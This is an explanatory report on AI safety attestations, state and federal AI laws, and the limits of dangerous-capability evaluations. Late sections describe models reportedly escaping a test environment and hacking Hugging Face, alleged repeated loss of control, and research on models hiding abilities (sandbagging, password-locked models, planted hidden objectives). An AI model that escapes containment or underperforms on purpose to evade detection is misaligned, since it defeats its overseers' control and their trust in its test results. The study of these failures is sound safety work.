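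Several contractors have settled cybersecurity cases brought by insiders, though the settlements do not prove every allegation. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 after its former cybersecurity director, Brian Markus, accused it of misrepresenting its security to win contracts. Markus received $2.61 million. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 after a former chief information officer of its research laboratory sued. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 in a case brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team.

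An insider can recognise a false security score that a government buyer would have no reason to doubt. Defence contractors score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110, and in January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142, but the company did not correct its figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The case was brought by the company's head of security, who was well placed to know the reported score was wrong, and MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025.

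Insiders can expose only what someone inside has discovered, so the Act should raise the candour rate more than the detection rate. The Act also works slowly. Markus sued in 2015 and the case settled seven years later, whereas the federal software form was mandatory for less than two years. Leiserson defended the form partly because it made claims against suppliers easier to bring. Without it, an employee who knows that a product is insecure needs some other false statement to sue over, such as a promise in the contract, and whether one exists now depends on what each agency decides to ask for.

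## What AI laws and bills ask developers to state

In 2024 California's legislature considered making AI developers certify, under penalty of perjury, why they believed a model was not dangerous. The governor vetoed the final bill. AI laws passed since have relied mainly on published safety policies and summaries of risk assessments, without a signed statement that the developer has nothing to report. These laws differ in what a developer must say when it has nothing to report, and California's current law may not require any statement.

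### SB 1047 and the "limited duty exemption"

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The June version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if outside experts would have to modify the model to bring it out.

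A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could give reasonable assurance that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. There were two chances to claim it:

- Before training, a developer could argue that the model would be no more capable overall than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that was already exempt. It had to send a new state agency a certification, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for this conclusion.
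- After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model and certify whether it now qualified, again under penalty of perjury. This certification had to include the test methods and results.

If a model did not qualify, the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, still had to certify every year that the company was complying with the bill, and describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have. Like New York's cybersecurity rule, the bill required a signed document whichever answer the developer gave.

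A developer with an exemption did not have to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down, or protect it against theft to the bill's standard. The null report therefore released the developer from most of the bill, which gave developers a strong reason to conclude that their models were harmless.

The bill tried to stop developers from reaching that conclusion simply because they hadn't looked for risks. An exemption gave no protection if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. Such a rule could raise the detection rate as well as the candour rate, and few attestation schemes in other industries have one. It was also rather harsh, because a developer could have lost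 its exemption over an unpublished weakness that only a competitor knew about.

The bill protected developers that made an honest mistake in claiming an exemption before training, if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied with the other rules.

Exemption by comparison could also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly certified a model, others could rely on that exemption for any model that was no more capable. If 20 models qualified this way, there would be 21 false nulls, even if the 20 later certificates were all honest.

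### The objection to perjury

Critics said that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous ability. The June amendments partly met this objection. The March version required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The June version required only "reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

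The penalty of perjury caused more alarm. Technology investors and start-up founders warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. That is broadly right, but California's penal code also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who swore that "this model has no hazardous capability" might therefore have taken a real risk, and would have been much safer swearing that "we ran these tests and found none." The June text allowed the safer statement because it asked for the basis of the developer's conclusion.

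In August, Wiener agreed to amendments that removed the penalty of perjury and turned "certifications" into "statements of compliance", as Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments also dropped the proposed agency, so developers would send their statements to the state attorney general instead. Existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply.

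Another August change, which probably mattered as much as the one on perjury, allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the June version, the maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. After the amendment, a developer that filed a false statement about a model that had not yet endangered anyone would have faced no fine under the bill itself.

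The final version also had no limited duty exemption, so developers would not have had to certify that a model lacked a hazardous capability. Instead, every developer of a covered model would have filed a yearly statement of compliance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". Sceptics of attestations also worry about false reassurance, but Newsom was criticising the bill's choice of models, not the value of a signed statement.

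### A quarterly "none" about computing power

The US Commerce Department proposed a more conventional null report in the same month. Under its draft rule, a company would notify the department every quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then send questions, including some about safety test results. For the next seven quarters, a company with nothing new to report would have to file an "affirmation of no applicable activities".

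Unlike SB 1047's certificate, this denial concerned something the company could hardly fail to know, since nobody trains a model on that scale by accident. The detection rate would have been close to 100%, so nearly every false affirmation would have been a lie, and fear of punishment could have prevented most of them.

The seven-quarter rule would also have created a simple register of companies that had reported. Officials would have known to expect seven more filings from each and could have followed up on any that were missing. But the register would not have included companies that had never reported, so officials could not have used it to tell a new developer that ignored the rule from a company that had never trained a large model.

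The rule rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department seems never to have finalised the rule, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

### California's summary of "any assessment"

After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect at the start of 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they evaluate and reduce risks, and must then follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Developers choose most of the rules in their own frameworks.

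When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If the assessments found nothing, the developer must disclose that in the report. This is a null report, but the law does not require a named officer to sign it.

Another clause covers internal use, where a company runs a model for its own purposes, such as writing software or helping with research. A company may do this for months before releasing the model, or may never release it. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

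It is unclear whether a developer that made no assessment must send the office anything. "Any assessment" could mean only assessments that exist, so a company without one would have nothing to summarise and the office would receive nothing, just as if the company had missed the deadline. The law firm O'Melveny seems to assume that every large developer will have made an assessment, since it describes the duty as reporting "their assessment" on a recurring basis.

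The framework offers some protection against the first reading. It must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that promised quarterly assessments and made none would break its own policy. But a company that promised one assessment a year could probably go three quarters without one. A short addition to the clause would fix this by requiring a developer with no new assessment to say so and give the date of its last one.

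Outsiders would not learn the answer anyway, because California exempts these summaries from its public records law. No independent group can count the missing summaries the way DeVito and colleagues counted missing clinical trial results.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader than its reporting duties. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever the statement appears. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that publishes "our tests found no dangerous capability" already takes on some liability. It can avoid that liability by omitting the sentence from a blog post, but it must still include its assessments in a release report.

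The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, after amendments agreed between legislators and the governor, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The department has for years collected cybersecurity certificates and fined firms for improper ones, but the RAISE Act, like California's law, relies on frameworks and reports and requires no equivalent certificate. The sponsors' summary of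 the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how it evaluated them. If no independent outside evaluator took part, the signatory must also justify that. A developer that found nothing therefore still has to explain how it looked, which makes its report more informative than a bare denial.

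The Code is weaker on later reports. Signatories must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update if the model has not changed, even though users can find new abilities in an unchanged model. Periodic safety reports on medicines have no such exception. A signatory must still update its report if it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, but if it sends nothing, the AI Office cannot tell whether it has checked.

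Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying misleading information in response to a formal request.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed national AI rules on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Every company that trains a sufficiently large model would have to publish a report when releasing it. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have further duties, and those with at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier.

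The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its structure from SB 53 but changes several details that affect null reports.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Of "any assessment" | Of "an assessment" |
| Schedule for the summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the government accepts |
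| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside check | None required | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a verifier for very large ones |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

Changing "any" to "an" means a developer must send a summary of an assessment every quarter and cannot easily argue that it had none to summarise. The penalty is also daily, so a summary that arrived 90 days late could cost up to $90 million, compared with $1 million in California.

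Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department every year, and the department would publish a list of registered developers. Officials could compare that list with the summaries they had received. The summaries would be confidential, so the public would know which companies had to submit one but not which had done so.

The bill's main ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only the report that accompanies a model's release and makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Separate clauses penalise false registration details and material misstatements or omissions in the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment. None of these clauses mentions the quarterly summaries.

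That gap may matter less than it seems, because the summaries would go to a federal department, and the federal false-statements law applied in *Brogan* already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to one. That law is less likely to apply to a release report, which goes on the company's website, so the bill's ban covers the document for which it is most needed. But neither the ban nor the federal law would cover a blog post or an interview, whereas SB 53 covers both.

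### The verifier's signature

The FRONTIER Act's nearest equivalent to a nothing-to-report attestation would come from the verifier, which would have to report at least every six months on whether a very large developer's policies and safeguards were adequate. The person in charge would sign a statement that the report was accurate and "does not omit any material information". This closely resembles Milgrom's "I have reported everything I know", except that an outsider would sign it.

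The verifier would also have to describe its methods, the materials it reviewed, and any limits on its access, so readers could see what it had not examined. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to send a correction. New York's cybersecurity certificates, by contrast, cover a past year, and a firm's next one may be many months away.

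To get a favourable report under the bill, a model would need safeguards good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could still have dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might meet that standard if it was also very useful and the verifier trusted its safeguards.

Verifiers would also face less legal risk than SB 1047's signers. The bill forbids them from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its section on verification sets fines only for developers. A dishonest verifier could lose its licence. A lawsuit against it over death or serious injury in a disaster would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and the bill would rule out other lawsuits over the harm. This protection might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it leaves the possible loss of a licence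 as their main incentive to be careful. The department might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations were qualified.

The first verified reports could take about two years to arrive, even if everyone kept to the timetable. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to report.

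The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsors the bill. States would probably be unable to require developers to sign a statement about dangerous capabilities, so Congress would have to add that requirement to the federal bill.

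Congress has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

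### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments to the federal government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

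The combination of internal controls and outside auditors resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley system for company accounts. Companies have until December to hire auditors, and will have to choose them before the standards exist, but that deadline does not cover publishing the auditors' findings. An auditor's statement that it found no problems would be hard to interpret unless readers knew which standards it had applied. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped taking part would not break the law, though it would have to explain itself to the White House.

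### Alleged breaches of SB 53

SB 53 seems to have led to no public penalties in its first 11 months. The main allegations have come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group argued that if the policy was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

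The group's second set of allegations, in September, concerned missing reports. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Forlini found no tiers in the documents for OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

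OpenAI had assessed its recent models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. It disclosed that it had given Astra the highest risk rating for cyberattacks. But that policy has no category for loss of control, so a reader could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed that danger and found little to report or had not assessed it at all.

The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers because OpenAI had published a framework listing what it would report. OpenAI wrote that list and can change it. If it had never promised to report the tiers, nobody could have identified them as missing. Requiring developers to keep their own promises can therefore discourage them from making specific ones, unless the law also sets a minimum.

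### The Hugging Face hack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a contained testing environment and reached the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Loss of control must be reported under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury.

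The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its list of safety incidents included "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls", whether or not anyone was hurt. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

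California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

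The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. The state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

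The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claim yet. If it is correct, SB 53 probably did not require incident reports for most of those episodes, because there is no indication that they injured anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, so the same episodes could require dozens of reports.

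A required quarterly statement that "no model escaped our control during testing" could have revealed such episodes earlier. A company with dozens of them would have had to disclose them, sign a false statement or miss the filing. But the company's lawyers would have looked closely at the word "escaped", and a developer with poor monitoring might have signed in good faith because it had not noticed any episodes. A legislator who wanted this statement would need to define loss of control as precisely as New York defines multi-factor authentication, and none of these texts does so.

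## What a finding of no dangerous capability shows

Frontier developers already publish statements that resemble nothing-to-report attestations. They usually release a model with a system card that describes the model's abilities and safety tests, and many of these cards report that the model falls below some level of danger. A developer can report this sincerely and still produce a false null, because its tests may miss a dangerous ability. The detection rate therefore matters at least as much as the candour rate.

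### How an evaluation runs

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause harm and how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, which most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

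Nobody can safely test whether a model helps novices make a weapon by giving them the model and a laboratory. Testers instead choose tasks that stand in for parts of the job. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Cyber testers may ask a model to break into a simulated network. In an uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with or without the model's help.

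Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They can switch off the filters that block dangerous answers, supply software tools, rewrite the instructions, allow more attempts or train the model on worked examples. METR found that only seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to full elicitation.

Finally, testers score the results, often against human experts, and the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. That decision depends heavily on judgement, because the score measures performance on test tasks while the threshold describes what someone could do in the real world.

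SecureBio had about a week in April 2026 to assess two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biological filters off. The model beat all the expert scores on tests of knowledge. It also did well on tasks it had to carry out itself, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive. Expert-level answers don't prove that a model could help a novice build a weapon, but they do rule out the simplest argument that it couldn't, which is that it lacks the knowledge.

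### What "below the threshold" means

A finding that a model is below a threshold means the developer tested a particular version in particular ways and judged that it lacked the ability the threshold describes. It does not mean the model is harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated the new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but found that they did not reach Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's policy, a High model can significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, so a model below Critical may still need strong safeguards.

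The same words can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft's top level for weapons, Critical, includes models that make it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical level for biology and chemistry covers only models that help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete all the laboratory work without a human. A model that helped a low-skilled person make a known weapon could therefore be Critical at Microsoft but not at OpenAI.

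Many thresholds are also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores assess what companies promised, not what their tests found, but a vague threshold gives a developer more freedom to decide that a model has not crossed it.

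### No successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a model fails a task in all 50 of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit (6%). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

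A malicious user can try more than once. At a success rate of 5.8%, the user would have a 45% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 50. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can quickly see whether an attack has worked, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out which version of them was right.

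In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests that count harmful answers. Kaur argues that critics underrate clean results when the harm would be fairly common, and that developers overrate them when it would be rare. The table shows how often a model that gives harmful answers at the rate in the first column would still pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set.

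| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of none in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean results shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same results shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A reader who knows only that the test found nothing cannot tell which case applies.

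The attempts also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Fifty attempts might be five tasks tried ten times each. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 attempts count as about 26 independent ones under Kaur's correction, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to roughly 11%. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 50 attempts count as only five, and the limit is 45%. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous reply, has likewise run only one trial.

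Developers seldom publish enough data to make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. That result was Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what a user would experience.

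### Untried tasks and stronger elicitation

The 5.8% limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. A model that fails all 50 attempts to find flaws in web browsers could still succeed 80% of the time against a power station's control system. Further failures on browser tasks would lower the 5.8% limit without revealing anything about power stations.

A finding of no dangerous capability also applies only to the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities. If they gave the model no software tools, the result does not show what it could do with them. Users may later find better instructions or build better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators may not match the resources and expertise of a hostile state.

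Uplift studies can be misread in a similar way. Suppose 4 of 20 volunteers succeed at a task without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with the model raising the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how much help would be worrying and claim safety only if the plausible range of results falls entirely within that limit. It also recommends studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect.

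*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". A clean result can still be useful evidence. A model that repeatedly fails simple steps in a task, despite strong efforts to elicit the capability, is less likely to manage the whole task than a model that nobody has tested.

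### OpenAI's findings on biology and hacking

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model said that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below the threshold for dangerous capability. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objects that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion, or which results would have changed it.

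One of OpenAI's results also depended on the format of the test. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier test had reached a ceiling. It was probably too easy to show the difference between the models, so a reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

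During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped arguing that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biological abilities. They acknowledged that the models might have such abilities and argued instead that safeguards would prevent misuse, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach", according to a copy of the page captured by ConductAtlas. This policy makes a missed ability less dangerous because the developer adds protection without waiting for proof.

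OpenAI still relied on null findings elsewhere. In July 2026, it concluded that GPT-5.6 was below Critical in cybersecurity. As evidence, it reported that the model's two strongest versions could find vulnerabilities and parts of attacks, but in testing could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. This is more informative than a bare denial because it shows where the models fell short.

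OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced 56 days later that the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Astra is a stronger model, so this does not prove that the July finding was wrong. But a finding of no dangerous capability can quickly stop describing a company's best model, and a yearly attestation could have missed this change for months.

### Anthropic's findings by comparison

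Anthropic also bases some findings on comparisons with models it has already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reported that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier because Anthropic already had more capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose "very low" alignment risk. Alignment risk is the risk that a model will cause harm by acting against its developers' intentions, so it depends on the model's behaviour as well as its abilities.

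Comparing a model with a stronger one saves repeated work, and the weaker model probably poses less risk in most cases. But any mistake in assessing the stronger model can carry over to the assessment of the weaker one, as it could have under SB 1047's exemptions. A model that is weaker overall may also be better at one dangerous task.

The rating behind the comparison changed. In a later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Someone who read only the Opus 5 card would not know that the company had become less confident.

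Anthropic openly records some corrections in a dated change log in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026, it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Anthropic also acknowledges in the log that it had described a change to one test's grading that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Neither entry shows that a finding of no dangerous capability was false, but without the log, a reader comparing two versions of the card could not have told a clerical correction from a new assessment.

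Elicitation was a bigger problem in an earlier case. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that the company had substantially under-elicited the model on at least one test and probably more. If so, the tests could not support the claim, though it may still have been true.

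### How reviewers scored the reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Under the standard, a developer should explain the threat, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, give the uncertainty in the scores, and state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Developers may leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

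Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two reviewers scored the report separately, then settled their disagreements with the help of the third reviewer. They also invited the companies to object.

| Report | Test or group of tests | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
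| o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports included an example question, full details of the elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Without such conditions, a company can interpret almost any score as below the threshold. A report can also omit a comparison that readers need. The Gemini report, for example, compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

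All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. It came out after the developers had published these reports, so low scores do not show that the developers ignored a standard. But the reviewers chose some of the most detailed reports available, and other companies' reports would probably have scored lower.

Reviews with a wider scope found similar gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) contrasted two system cards, one with quantitative results from dozens of hacking challenges and the other with minimal detail and no numbers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. These omissions make it hard to judge even an outside tester's statement that it found nothing.

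Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made the more basic objection that companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety, even when a model had performed strongly. A report that met every STREAM criterion would answer much of this criticism, but it could still describe a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal for documenting tests, raises a version of the paperwork hypothesis when it warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it showed that a test was rigorous.

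### Planting an ability for the test to find

Models may recognise tests or underperform in them, so a low score can understate what a model can do. In known-positive tests, which offer a partial check, researchers give a model an ability, hide it, and see whether testers can find it. Polio officials similarly check that clinics are finding paralysis from other causes, as a sign that they would also find polio.

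Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. Because they knew the password, they could measure the models' full ability and then how much of it they could recover without the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples.

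The method became unreliable when good examples were unavailable, which could be a serious problem for the most dangerous abilities. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write the correct demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues had some success with training that only rewarded good answers, but the testers had to be able to recognise a good answer and the model needed reasonable examples to start from.

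In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of testers to examine five models, two of which hid an ability. After 160 hours, the testers had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two that hid an ability and wrongly flagged all three that did not. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

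The result was more useful for measuring abilities than for identifying which models had hidden ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability. It also improved some models without hidden abilities, which made it hard for testers to tell why a score had risen. A developer checking a capability threshold can tolerate that uncertainty because it needs to know only what the model can do after training.

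The exercise included too few models to establish a reliable detection rate. At 95% confidence, finding the ability in both models is compatible with missing it in as many as 78% of similar models. Finding it in thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for other reasons. Both models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack.

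*AuditBench* (2026) describes a more successful exercise, in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* provides a collection of models with planted behaviours for comparing automated methods. But finding a hidden objective is a different task from finding a hidden ability, so success at the first does not establish a detection rate for hidden abilities.

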